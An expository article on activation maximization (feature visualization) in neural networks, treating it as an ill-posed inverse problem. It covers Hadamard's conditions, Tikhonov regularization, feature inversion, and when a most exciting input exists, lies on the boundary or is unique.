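# Activation maximization as an ill-posed inverse problem

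## What is activation maximization, and why call it an ill-posed inverse problem?

Activation maximization, also commonly called feature visualization, is a technique for studying neural networks. It starts from an arbitrary input and changes it step by step until one chosen part of the network responds as strongly as the search can make it. Researchers mostly use the technique on networks that process images, so the result is usually a picture, which they interpret as showing what the chosen part detects.

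A *unit* is whatever single number someone wants to explain. It may be a neuron at one position in the image, a channel (one filter applied at every position) or a classifier's output for one class. It may also be a direction in activation space (a weighted mixture of neurons) or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active components. In every case, an input x produces a number a(x), the unit's activation, and activation maximization searches for an x that makes a(x) large.

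The choice of which number to maximize affects the quality of the picture. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which converts raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an illustrated guide to the technique, reports that maximizing logits produces better-looking pictures than maximizing probabilities. One likely reason is that the easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to reduce the evidence for other classes, such as cat or fox, which doesn't require making the picture look more like a dog. The guide also mentions that the softmax may simply be harder to optimize through.

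Using the picture to conclude what a unit detects means inferring a cause from its effect. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, and they have studied for more than a century when such inferences can be trusted.

### From preferred stimuli to gradient ascent

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents this experiment as the model for the work on artificial networks. In its account, the bar is the cell's preferred stimulus, and people call the cell an edge detector for that reason.

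Physiologists later used computers to run the search. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, review several decades of this work, starting with ALOPEX, an algorithm that early experimenters tried on neurons in the frog's visual tectum. ALOPEX perturbs the stimulus at random, correlates the perturbations with changes in firing rate, and moves the stimulus in the direction that seems to increase firing. Other groups used genetic algorithms, which keep and recombine the stimuli that draw the most spikes. Computer-run searches are still in use. *A software platform for real-time and adaptive neuroscience experiments* describes one in live fish that found the peak responses of 300 neurons with only about 15 stimuli, on average, because each stimulus yielded recordings from all the neurons at once.

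Studying an artificial network is easier because software can compute exactly how a(x) changes with each pixel. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) were the first to build a visualization method on this calculation, and they named the method activation maximization. They had begun by looking through a dataset for the images that excite a unit most, but it is unclear how many of these images to keep or how to combine them, and it is hard to tell which part of an image excites the unit. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch.

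So Erhan and colleagues dropped the restriction to existing images and posed an optimization problem:

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

The constraint fixes the norm of the input, which is roughly its overall contrast. A unit in the first layer shows why some constraint is necessary. Before any nonlinearity, its activation is a weighted sum of pixels, a(x) = w·x, so doubling x doubles the activation and there is no maximum. With the norm fixed at ρ, the solution is x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's own filter, rescaled. This image describes the unit completely, up to scale and an additive constant. People who use the method hope that something similar holds deeper in the network, where there is no filter to display.

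Deeper units are nonlinear, and the problem has no formula for its solution. The usual recourse is gradient ascent:

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x.

The derivative on the right has one entry per pixel, each giving the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. The step size η sets how far to move. Ordinary training also uses backpropagation to compute derivatives, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still states the method in nearly the same words and symbols as the original, but omits the constraint on the norm.

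In the first experiments, Erhan and colleagues trained deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes. They started each search from random pixels, followed the gradient, rescaled the input after every step to the average norm of the training examples, and stopped when the activation had nearly ceased to rise. They ran nine searches per unit from different starting points and were surprised to find that most ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They also fed each optimized pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for.

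When they moved to patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on one answer. They guessed that the method had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple to model. Almost everyone now works with larger images, so this short passage on limitations is more relevant today than the main finding.

A *maximizer* is an input at which the stated objective reaches its largest value. An *optimized input* is the input a search returns. Gradient ascent searches locally, so an optimized input may be only a local maximizer, or may fall short of even a local maximum.

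### What the search returns when nothing restrains it

The update rule above produces noise when it is run unchanged on a modern image classifier. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the AlexNet classifier. The search started from a random image and raised the output, and the network classified the final image as a bell pepper. But a person looking at that image sees a high-frequency pattern and no pepper.

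A search that starts from a photograph can fail in a related way, by ending at an adversarial example, an image that differs only slightly from the original but receives a different label. In a well-known case, a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich".

*Feature Visualization* reports that noise appears even when the step size is carefully tuned. Part of the noise comes from the network's architecture. Many networks contain layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values into one, and each such layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Gradient ascent adds that pattern to the image at every step. The guide notes that this doesn't fully explain the noise, and that a long enough search also tends to produce some of what the unit actually detects, obscured by the noise.

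The bell pepper search succeeded as optimization but failed as evidence, because nobody can tell from the result what the unit does on photographs. The usual fix is to add a regularizer R(x), a penalty, constraint or processing step that favours some inputs over others regardless of how the unit responds to them. When R is a penalty, the search maximizes a(x) − R(x). If R(x) is large for jagged images, the search produces smoother ones, and with some care these begin to contain recognizable pieces of pepper. Some of what they show comes from the unit and some from R. Separating the two contributions requires a theory of what regularizers do, which the study of inverse problems provides.

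### Forward problems, inverse problems and Hadamard's conditions

A forward problem runs from causes to effects. Given the density of the tissue at every point in a patient's chest, physics predicts how much of an X-ray beam gets through along each line. The inverse problem runs from the measured beams back to the tissue. Wang, Valavanis and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches*, write the general case as

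H(x) = y,

where x is the unknown, y the measurements and H the forward operator, the map that takes the one to the other. Real measurements contain noise, so the analyst never has y itself, only some version of it within a distance δ.

In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set out the conditions under which a mathematical problem is well-posed:

1. A solution exists.
2. The solution is unique.
3. The solution changes continuously with the data.

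A problem that fails any of them is ill-posed. The third condition, stability, most often causes trouble in practice, because without it an analyst with noisy data can get a badly wrong answer without warning. In the lecture notes *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, Clason (2020) says that ill-posedness is the mathematically relevant part and that the subject has the wrong name.

Differentiation is a good example from those notes because it looks harmless. Suppose someone measures a curve y(t) to find its slope, and the measurement error is a ripple, δ sin(kt/δ). The ripple's height is δ, but its slope swings between −k and k. With δ = 0.001 and k = 10, the measured curve is within 0.001 of the true one, but its slope is off by as much as 10, and shrinking δ does not reduce that error. Clason adds that whether a problem is well-posed depends on how one measures distance. If "close" meant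 close in slope as well as in height, the ripple would count as a large error and differentiation would be well-posed. Whether two pictures are close also depends on the measure, such as whether one compares pixels or what a viewer recognizes in them.

### A linear example, and Tikhonov's remedy

If a problem has finitely many unknowns and its forward map is linear and invertible, the solution depends continuously on the data, but a small change in the data can still cause a very large change in the solution. Mathematicians call such a sensitive problem ill-conditioned, and it can arise with only two unknowns.

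Let y = Kx, where K multiplies the first component of x by 1 and the second by 0.01. These multipliers are the *singular values* of K, the factors by which any matrix stretches or shrinks its inputs along certain perpendicular directions. If the true input is x = (1, 1), the exact data are y = (1, 0.01). If each measurement is 0.05 too high, the measured data are (1.05, 0.06). Inverting K divides these by 1 and 0.01, which gives x = (1.05, 6).

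The first component is off by 0.05 and the second by 5. Clason gives the general rule that a data error of size δ along a direction with singular value σ becomes an error of δ/σ in the solution. For the second component, this is 0.05/0.01 = 5. The forward map shrinks that component by a factor of 100, so inversion has to multiply it by 100, along with any noise in it.

Tikhonov regularization, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, gives up on solving the equation exactly. It looks instead for the x that minimizes

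‖Kx − y‖² + α‖x‖².

The first term asks for agreement with the data, the second for a small x, and the number α > 0 sets the exchange rate between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each direction separately,

x = [σ²/(σ² + α)] · (y/σ).

This is the naive answer y/σ times a *filter factor* between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 1 where σ² is much larger than α, which leaves the component nearly unchanged, and close to 0 where σ² is much smaller. *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2025), a tutorial that uses the method to sharpen blurred barcodes, describes the aim as suppressing the components with small singular values while leaving the others nearly untouched.

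For the second component of the example, where σ² = 0.0001 and the true value is 1, the outcome depends on α like this:

| α | Filter factor | Recovered value | Error from noise | Error from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.00 | +5.00 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 3.00 | +2.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.55 | +0.45 | −0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | +0.05 | −0.99 |

At α = 0.01, the noise has shrunk from 5 to 0.05. The first component hardly changes, at 1.04, but the second, whose true value is 1, has almost vanished. That loss is *bias*, an error that the penalty would cause even with perfect data. Choosing α means trading this bias against the noise. *Method of Fundamental Solutions with Optimal Regularization Techniques for the Cauchy Problem* (2008) splits the total error in the same way, into a part due to noise that dominates when α is small and a part due to regularization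 that dominates when α is large.

The value 0.06 in the last row is stable, but we learn little about x from it. It is near zero because the penalty pulls it towards zero. If we instead penalize the second component's distance from 7, with α = 0.01 and the same data, the recovered value is 6.99. The measurement alone, if its error is at most 0.05 in either direction, only confines the component to between 1 and 11. Along a direction that the forward map nearly erases, the recovered value therefore depends mostly on the penalty, even though the person who chose it may not have intended to assume anything about that direction.

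The guarantees are weaker for neural networks because they are nonlinear. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) proves, under standard assumptions on the forward map, that the Tikhonov objective has at least one minimizer. It also proves a limited form of stability. If the data converge to a limit, the corresponding minimizers have a convergent subsequence, whose limit is a minimizer for the limiting data. When there are several minimizers, the solution may keep jumping between the neighbourhoods of two of them, even as the changes in the data become arbitrarily small. A penalty that guarantees existence can therefore fail to guarantee Hadamard's other two conditions, uniqueness and stability.

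We can also set up the problem probabilistically. A *prior* p(x) is a probability distribution over inputs that describes how plausible each one is before we see the data. The *MAP estimate* (maximum a posteriori) is the most probable input given both the prior and the data. *Deep Learning Techniques for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2020) gives smoothness away from edges as a typical example of prior knowledge about images. Wang and colleagues point out that if the noise is Gaussian, minimizing squared misfit plus a penalty is the same as computing a MAP estimate, with the penalty acting as the negative logarithm of the prior. Whether the penalties in activation maximization can be interpreted the same way depends on how people apply them.

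### Two problems under one name

"What does this unit respond to?" runs together two questions, and they have different mathematics.

The *input problem* is to find the input that excites a given unit most. The *interpretation problem* is to infer from one or more optimized inputs how the unit behaves on other inputs. A computer works on the first problem, while a person usually works on the second by looking at the optimized inputs. Erhan and colleagues already noted this division when they wrote that their method produces features, but "it is up to us to decide which examples would 'fit' these features".

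| | Input problem | Interpretation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The unit, with its weights; in equation form, also a target activation | One or more optimized inputs, their activations and the settings of the search |
| Unknown | An input x | The unit's response a(x) across natural inputs, or a short description that predicts it |
| Forward map | The network, from x to a(x) | The search, from the function a to a picture |

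Natural inputs are inputs of the kind the network receives in training and use. In the table's last row, the forward map of the interpretation problem takes in an entire function, the unit's response to every possible image, and produces one picture. That map is the same procedure used to attempt the input problem, so whatever goes wrong in the input problem becomes a defect in the evidence for the interpretation problem. For instance, if different random starts lead to different pictures, the interpreter's data depend on chance.

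The input problem looks most like a textbook inverse problem when the goal is to reach a chosen activation t instead of the maximum, which means solving a(x) = t for the input x. Many image classifiers take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so there are 150,528 unknowns and only one equation. Near any solution where the gradient of a is not zero, the solutions form a surface of 150,527 dimensions, and moving along it doesn't change the activation.

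Neuroscientists call these sets iso-response surfaces, and DiMattina and Zhang describe experiments designed to trace them. In locust auditory receptors, the combinations of two or three pure tones that drew equal responses lay on ellipses, consistent with the hypothesis that the receptor sums sound energy. Finding only the single best tone would have revealed much less about the receptor. Tracing the surfaces worked because the space had only two or three dimensions, and DiMattina and Zhang warn that it may be a formidable computation in high-dimensional spaces.

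The *maximizer* can be unique even though there is only one equation for 150,528 unknowns. At a peak in the interior of the allowed region, the derivative with respect to every pixel must be zero, which gives as many equations as unknowns. In practice, though, people stop a search when the activation passes some threshold or after a set number of steps, as Nguyen and colleagues note. A search that stops at a threshold has only found one point at or above that level.

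The small study *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training* (Punjabi and Katsaggelos, 2017) shows how the interpretation problem arises in ordinary work. The researchers trained a standard image network to distinguish tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers, and it reached 93 percent accuracy on held-out images. Yet the optimized inputs for its four outputs showed little more than coloured lines and shapes, while those for a network trained on all thousand ImageNet classes showed recognizable frog eyes and flamingo necks. The researchers concluded that an easier task yields simpler features.

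That may well be right, since green streaks are enough to tell a frog from a hamburger. But it is a conclusion about response functions drawn from pictures that also depend on the search's clipping and smoothing steps. Two units could respond alike to photographs of frogs and still send the search to different places, because most of the images it tests are nothing like photographs. Settling the question would require measuring responses to other inputs, such as frogs that are not green.

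### Feature inversion: matching the whole vector

A neighbouring technique looks so similar that people sometimes treat the two as one. *Feature inversion* starts from a real image x₀, records the network's activations Φ(x₀) at some layer, throws the image away, and tries to reconstruct it from the activations alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this by minimizing

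‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x),

starting from random noise. This is Tikhonov's recipe with a neural network as the forward map and an image regularizer in place of ‖x‖², and nobody would hesitate to call it an inverse problem. It has data (the recorded vector), a forward map (the layers up to that point) and a true image that once existed.

It also has many solutions. From the 1,000 numbers that a classifier computes just before its softmax, Mahendran and Vedaldi produced five clearly different reconstructions of the same photograph, all practically equivalent in terms of the network's output. A thousand equations constrain the image much more than one does, but with 150,528 unknowns they still leave about 149,500 directions free. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the variety among the reconstructions to see which differences between images the network discards. They found that this variety grows with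 depth. Several layers preserve photographically accurate information, while later ones let more and more vary.

Researchers used similar gradient methods to invert much smaller networks well before the present generation of image classifiers, though without regularizers designed for natural images. Others trained a second network to invert the first. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) points out that when many images share one code, a network trained to return a single answer may return something like their average, which hides the ambiguity one would want to study.

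The 2015 paper also uses one formula for feature inversion and activation maximization, in which both minimize a loss plus a regularizer. Only the loss differs. Inversion uses the squared distance between the activations of x and the recorded activations, while activation maximization uses −a(x), the negative of the chosen component.

The squared distance used in inversion cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero at x₀. The negative activation has no built-in lower bound, so a best input may not exist without a constraint. Inversion also has an original code against which to measure error, while activation maximization does not. On HOG, a hand-designed image descriptor that records the directions of edges, Mahendran and Vedaldi reported that the codes of their reconstructions differed from the original codes by 28 percent on average, compared with 66 percent for an earlier method.

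### The objection that this is only optimization

One could object to the whole framing because of that last difference. The network is software that computes the same a(x) every time, to within rounding error, so there is no measurement noise. No hidden image produced the activation, so there is no true image for a reconstruction to recover or get wrong. Punjabi and Katsaggelos do state that activation maximization "can be cast as an inverse problem", but they give the idea one sentence before moving on to the algorithm. If the objection is right, calling the problem ill-posed adds nothing to calling it "a hard non-convex optimization problem".

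The objection is largely correct about the input problem. Much of regularization theory is about convergence to the truth, meaning that the regularized solution should approach the real x as the noise shrinks and α shrinks with it at a suitable rate. This has no counterpart when there is no real x. Strictly speaking, an optimized input also can't be biased, since there is no true picture for it to deviate from. Hadamard's three conditions do carry over by analogy. One can still ask whether a most exciting input exists, whether it is unique, and whether it changes a little or a lot when someone retrains the network with slightly different weights or changes the step size. In the third question, the unit and the settings of the procedure take the place of the measured data.

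Questions of existence, uniqueness and stability still arise if activation maximization is treated purely as optimization. Optimization theory has its own notion of well-posedness, also due to Tikhonov: a minimization problem is well-posed if it has exactly one minimizer and every sequence of candidates whose values approach the minimum converges to it. Work on this notion continues, as in *A New Notion of Tykhonov Well-Posedness for Optimization Problems* (2023). The textbook *Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2020) covers the stability of minimizers under perturbation as a standard topic and takes its motivating example from inverse problems.

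The objection fails even for the input problem in two settings. The first is the living brain, where a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, so the search involves real noise. DiMattina and Zhang add that the neuron adapts during the experiment, so repeated probing can shift the optimum while the search is under way.

The other setting is privacy research, where people call the same search model inversion and use it to try to extract the photographs a network was trained on. A true image exists in this setting. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) tried activation maximization as a baseline and got images that somewhat resembled the training classes in meaning, but were worse reconstructions than those from its own method. This should be expected, because the search maximizes activation, and a training photograph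 need not be the input with the highest activation.

The interpretation problem is an inverse problem in the full sense. The unknown is the unit's response across natural inputs, which is fixed before anyone runs a search. A claim about that response can be true or false, and we can test it by showing the network a thousand new photographs and counting how often the claim predicts the activation. The evidence is indirect, since it consists of a few pictures at the extreme end of the unit's range. It is also noisy, because random starting points, step sizes and stopping rules all affect the pictures. Finally, a regularizer can bias the interpretation in the ordinary sense. If it makes a texture look like a whole animal, the viewer may wrongly predict that the unit will respond only to whole animals.

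As a defender of the objection might point out, the response function is not hidden either, since the weights are on disk and anyone can compute a(x) for any image. This makes artificial networks far more convenient to study than brains. But the interpreter still lacks an explanation, meaning a description short enough to hold in mind that still predicts the unit's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for treating explanations in general as parameters of a simplified model, inferred from a finite record of the network's computations. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found emotional responses in a dead fish, and the paper collects cases in which popular interpretability methods yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

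DiMattina and Zhang point out that we can calculate a neuron's optimal stimulus from a complete model of it, but can't recover the model from the optimal stimulus, which is why interpretation is hard. This is true even for the linear unit, where the picture is the filter itself. Every strictly increasing function of w·x has the same maximizer at fixed norm, so a unit that responds in proportion to the match between input and filter produces the same picture as one that stays almost silent until the match is nearly perfect.

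The missing property is called *identifiability*. Something is identifiable if the available evidence and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions that in interpretability the term is only an analogy until someone turns the question into an explicit problem of statistical inference. The paper says this requires specifying which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to score a wrong answer.

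For activation maximization, the questions might be what the unit's activations are on a given set of photographs, the admissible explanations might be phrases such as "responds to fur", and the score might be how well a person given the phrase can sort the photographs by activation. Someone who looks at an optimized input and labels the unit a "dog detector" has made all three choices without recording them, and a colleague who makes other choices can interpret the same image differently.

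## Does a most exciting input exist?

Hadamard's first condition is that a solution exists, and activation maximization can fail it even when the resulting picture looks fine. A linear unit has no most exciting input unless something limits the input's magnitude. Many image classifiers behave similarly because they are built from ReLUs, functions that keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

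### Units with no maximum

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number t multiplies its output by t. The same is true of a layer of weights, as long as the layer adds no constants, called biases. A ReLU network without biases therefore satisfies

a(tx) = t a(x) for every t > 0.

Mathematicians call such functions positively homogeneous. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural Networks* (2023) shows that networks of this kind with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function with this property, to within an error proportional to ‖x‖. But if one image gives an activation of 2, multiplying all its pixel values by 1,000 gives an activation of 2,000. So either the activation never rises above zero or it has no maximum. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) includes the one-dimensional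 version as a corollary, showing that a positively homogeneous function on a half-line is either zero everywhere or unbounded.

Real networks usually have biases, but these matter less as the input grows. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear plus a constant within each. If we keep scaling up an image by a factor t, it eventually stays in one region, where the activation is a straight line in t. If that line slopes upwards for even one image, the unit has no maximum. Biases can prevent this. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, so it reaches its maximum.

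Probabilities have an upper bound of 1, but they can still lack a maximum because no input reaches that bound. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is 0.9933 at z = 5 and 0.99995 at z = 10, but it is never 1. A softmax probability can't be 1 either, because every other class has a positive probability. Hein and colleagues prove that if we scale up almost any input to a ReLU classifier, the softmax probability of some class approaches 1. Their proof requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is a weak assumption for a trained network. When a class's probability approaches 1 in this way, a search can always find a slightly higher probability by increasing the contrast.

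On a computer, such a search does stop, at a point that depends on the number format. In single precision, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once z passes about 17, and the computed gradient soon becomes zero as well.

Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also study, don't have this problem. Their outputs are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from those examples, the bumps vanish and all K classes get nearly equal probability. If some input gives a class a probability above 1/K, a best input for that class must exist, because every input outside some large ball scores lower. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) achieves part of this benefit for ReLU networks by adding an extra class that has the highest probability far from the data. That result holds along each direction separately,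 so it doesn't prove on its own that a maximizer exists.

### Limits on the input

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. This restriction guarantees that a maximizer exists. By the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum on that set. (The set must be closed because the function x has no maximum on the numbers strictly below 1.) Standard network layers are continuous, so every unit has a maximizer among images with pixels from 0 to 1. If the pixels are 8-bit integers, there are only finitely many images, so at least one must produce the highest activation.

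Fixing the norm, as Erhan and colleagues did, also works. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (Paria, Santara and colleagues, 2016) sets the norm to 1 for this reason.

Even when a most exciting input is guaranteed to exist, it may be a poor picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi combined a hard limit on pixel intensity with a soft penalty on large values. The hard limit alone would have guaranteed existence, but they found that pixels tended to saturate without the penalty. They also observed that widening the allowed range raises activations correspondingly in networks without normalization layers. For a bias-free unit, doubling the limit exactly doubles the largest activation, so the activation value is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the limit. They note that rescaling the image does not change the output of networks with normalization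 layers.

### Which penalties grow fast enough

A penalty can also guarantee a maximizer without any limit on the pixels, if it eventually grows faster than the activation. Consider the squared L2 penalty:

J(x) = a(x) − λ‖x‖², with λ > 0.

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a(x) ≤ C‖x‖ + c for some constants C and c. The objective is then at most C‖x‖ + c − λ‖x‖², which falls towards minus infinity as the norm grows. Every input outside some large ball therefore scores worse than the blank image x = 0. The ball is closed and bounded and the objective is continuous, so by the extreme value theorem the objective has a maximum on the ball, which is also its maximum over all inputs.

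For a linear unit with w = (3, 4), the maximizer is w/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, this is (3, 4), and the objective there is 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. Halving λ doubles the contrast but does not change the pattern. This also holds for any bias-free ReLU unit that can be active. If an image u of norm 1 has positive activation g, its best scaled copy has norm g/(2λ) and an objective value of g²/(4λ), so for any λ the best pattern is the one with the largest g.

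Without the square in the penalty, no value of λ selects an image with a definite, nonzero contrast for the same linear unit. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) gives the objective as a(x) − λ‖x‖, with the norm unsquared. Scaling the filter direction to norm t then gives a score of (5 − λ)t. If λ = 4, the score grows without bound as t increases, and if λ = 6, the blank image scores highest. If λ = 5, every positive multiple of the filter scores the same as the blank image.

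*Total variation*, a popular penalty for making pictures smoother, has the same defect and another of its own. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, over neighbouring pixels i and j.

Nguyen and colleagues describe updates that raise the activation while lowering the image's total variation, and *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses the same approach. Multiplying an image by t > 0 multiplies its total variation by t. If the unit is bias-free, the penalized objective J(x) = a(x) − λTV(x) is therefore positively homogeneous as well. If J is positive for some image, scaling up that image makes J as large as we like. Otherwise, the blank image is a maximizer, with a score of zero.

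Total variation is also zero for every uniform image, however bright. If a bias-free unit responds at all to uniform grey, then brightening the grey raises the activation at no cost, and increasing λ doesn't help. Two units that each look at two pixels show both defects:

| Unit | λ | No pixel limits | Pixels from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 | No maximum | 0.5, at (1, 0) |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2 | 0, at every uniform image | 0, at every uniform image |
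| ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 | No maximum | 1.5, at (1, 0) |
| ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | 2 | No maximum | 1, at (1, 1) |

Squaring the differences between pixels in the penalty would give the first unit a maximum at a difference of 1/(2λ). It wouldn't give the second unit one, because that unit responds to uniform images. Adding even a small squared L2 penalty would give both units a maximizer. Biases can also do this. For example, the saturating unit ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), where z = x₁ − x₂, has a maximum at z = 1 under total variation with λ = 0.5.

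People rarely notice when a maximizer doesn't exist, because searches stop after a fixed number of steps. For a linear unit with weights w and no constraint on the input, n gradient steps of size η move the input by nηw, so the contrast of the result depends on the number of steps. If the software rescales the image for display, the viewer sees a normal-looking picture of the filter.

### When the best stimulus must lie on the boundary

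Once limits guarantee that a maximizer exists, the next thing to ask is where it lies. People tend to imagine a peak, a stimulus from which any small change lowers the response. DiMattina and Zhang have a theorem that rules this out for a certain class of networks. It has four conditions:

1. The network consists of successive layers, and each neuron has an increasing gain function, so more input always means more output.
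2. No layer has more neurons than the layer before it.
3. The weight matrices between layers are non-degenerate, meaning that they have the highest rank their size allows.
4. The experimenter describes stimuli by the values that enter the network, such as pixel luminances.

Under these conditions, the best stimulus in any closed and bounded set lies on the boundary of that set.

The proof uses the chain rule. Let Wₗ be the weight matrix of layer l and Dₗ the diagonal matrix of slopes of its gain functions. The gradient of the output is

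∇a = W₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂ … W_LᵀD_L.

The product that gives the gradient starts, from the right, with a nonzero vector. Multiplying this vector by positive slopes can't make it zero. Multiplying it by Wₗᵀ can't either, because the rows of Wₗ are linearly independent, which requires the layer to be no wider than the one before. The gradient is therefore never zero. It would have to be zero at a maximum in the interior, so no such maximum exists.

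A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output shows why width matters. Let its response be a(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1), where σ is the sigmoid. Both gain functions are increasing, but the response peaks at 0.46 when x = 0 and falls to 0.10 at x = ±3. The hidden layer is wider than the input, so the two neurons' contributions to the gradient can cancel.

ReLUs don't quite fit the theorem because they are flat below zero, but *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) covers them. It shows that in a layered network with at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input, every connected piece of a set of inputs with equal activation extends to infinity. A maximizer over a bounded set can therefore lie in the interior, but only if another lies on the boundary, because we can follow inputs of the same activation from the interior maximizer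 until we reach the boundary.

The best stimulus therefore depends partly on the limits placed on it. If the limit is on total power, the best stimulus has the greatest power allowed. DiMattina and Zhang note that many visual, auditory and somatosensory neurons fire more as contrast increases. If each pixel has its own limits, a stimulus is on the boundary when at least one pixel is at its limit. For a linear unit with w = (3, −0.1), the best input is (1, −1) if each pixel can range from −1 to 1, but about (0.999, −0.033) if the norm is at most 1. The second pixel barely affects the unit, but it is fully black in the first image and nearly mid-grey in the second.

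Something similar can happen when the aim isn't maximal firing. In *Adaptive stimulus design for dynamic recurrent neural network models*, Doruk and Zhang (2016) designed stimuli to estimate the parameters of a simulated two-neuron network, and the stimulus amplitudes clustered at the upper limit they had set.

### Networks that escape the theorem

The condition on width applies only to the *functional network*, the neurons that connect the inputs to the unit under study. DiMattina and Zhang point out that the functional network may narrow from layer to layer even if the whole network widens, but in modern image classifiers it often also widens. For example, VGG, a widely used classifier, has 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in its first layer. A unit in its second layer therefore depends on 75 pixel values (a 5 × 5 patch in three colours) through 576 first-layer neurons.

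Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also break the conditions. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) shows that a single block with a skip connection can compute |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x), which folds the number line in half. A final linear layer can turn this into 1 − |x|, which has a peak at zero. The paper also shows that attention and non-monotonic activation functions such as GELU and Swish make folding possible. GELU and Swish violate the first condition because they dip below zero before rising.

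Lin and Jegelka (2018), in *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, trained networks to recognize a disc in the plane to show the effect of skip connections. Fully connected ReLU networks with two neurons per layer failed at every depth tested. Networks with skip connections and one neuron per hidden layer marked out a bounded region when they had two or more hidden layers. Such networks can have interior peaks, though a given unit may still have its maximum on the boundary.

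In divisive normalization, the activity of other neurons scales down a neuron's response. According to DiMattina and Zhang, models of visual and auditory neurons that use divisive normalization can be rewritten in a form that the theorem covers.

The fourth condition explains why peaks are familiar in neuroscience. A neuron may respond best to a bar at 45 degrees, but the bar's angle is not one of the network's raw inputs, and raising the contrast at that angle can still increase firing. *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds* reports tuning peaks for visual neurons among images from generators, and the theorem doesn't rule out these peaks either.

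### A maximizer that exists may be hard to find

The extreme value theorem guarantees a maximizer but gives no method for finding it. For a ReLU network with limits on each pixel, one could in principle find it exactly by maximizing the activation within each linear region, which is easy, and comparing the results. But a single layer of 1,000 ReLUs can have up to 2^1000 on-off patterns, too many to check one by one.

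Gradient ascent only follows the local slope. Suppose a unit takes one input x between 0 and 4, and its response has tent-shaped peaks of height 1 at x = 1 and height 3 at x = 3, falling to zero at x = 2. With small steps, every search that starts strictly between 0 and 2 ends near the lower peak, with no evidence that a higher one exists. A search can also get stuck at the first image. If the unit is ReLU(w·x) and w·x is negative there, the gradient is zero and the image never changes.

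DiMattina and Zhang point out that a zero gradient may also indicate a saddle, where the response is highest along one direction and lowest along another. They consider genetic algorithms less likely to get stuck because these keep many stimuli spread across the space. But without prior knowledge of the neuron, an experimenter can't prove that any stimulus is the best one.

It is easier to show that a search missed the maximum than to show that it found it. The activation of an optimized input is only a lower bound on the maximum, so one photograph that meets the same constraints and activates the unit more strongly is enough. If the search used a penalty, the photograph must have a higher penalized score.

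## Is the most exciting input unique?

Even when a maximum exists, several inputs may reach it. One trivial reason is that many units depend on only part of the image. If the only limit is that pixels lie between 0 and 1, the pixels outside that part can take any values in this range without changing the activation. A penalty on the squared norm removes this ambiguity by driving those pixels to zero. The ambiguity is harder to remove when a unit responds equally to different patterns in the pixels it does depend on. Quadratic units are the simplest example.

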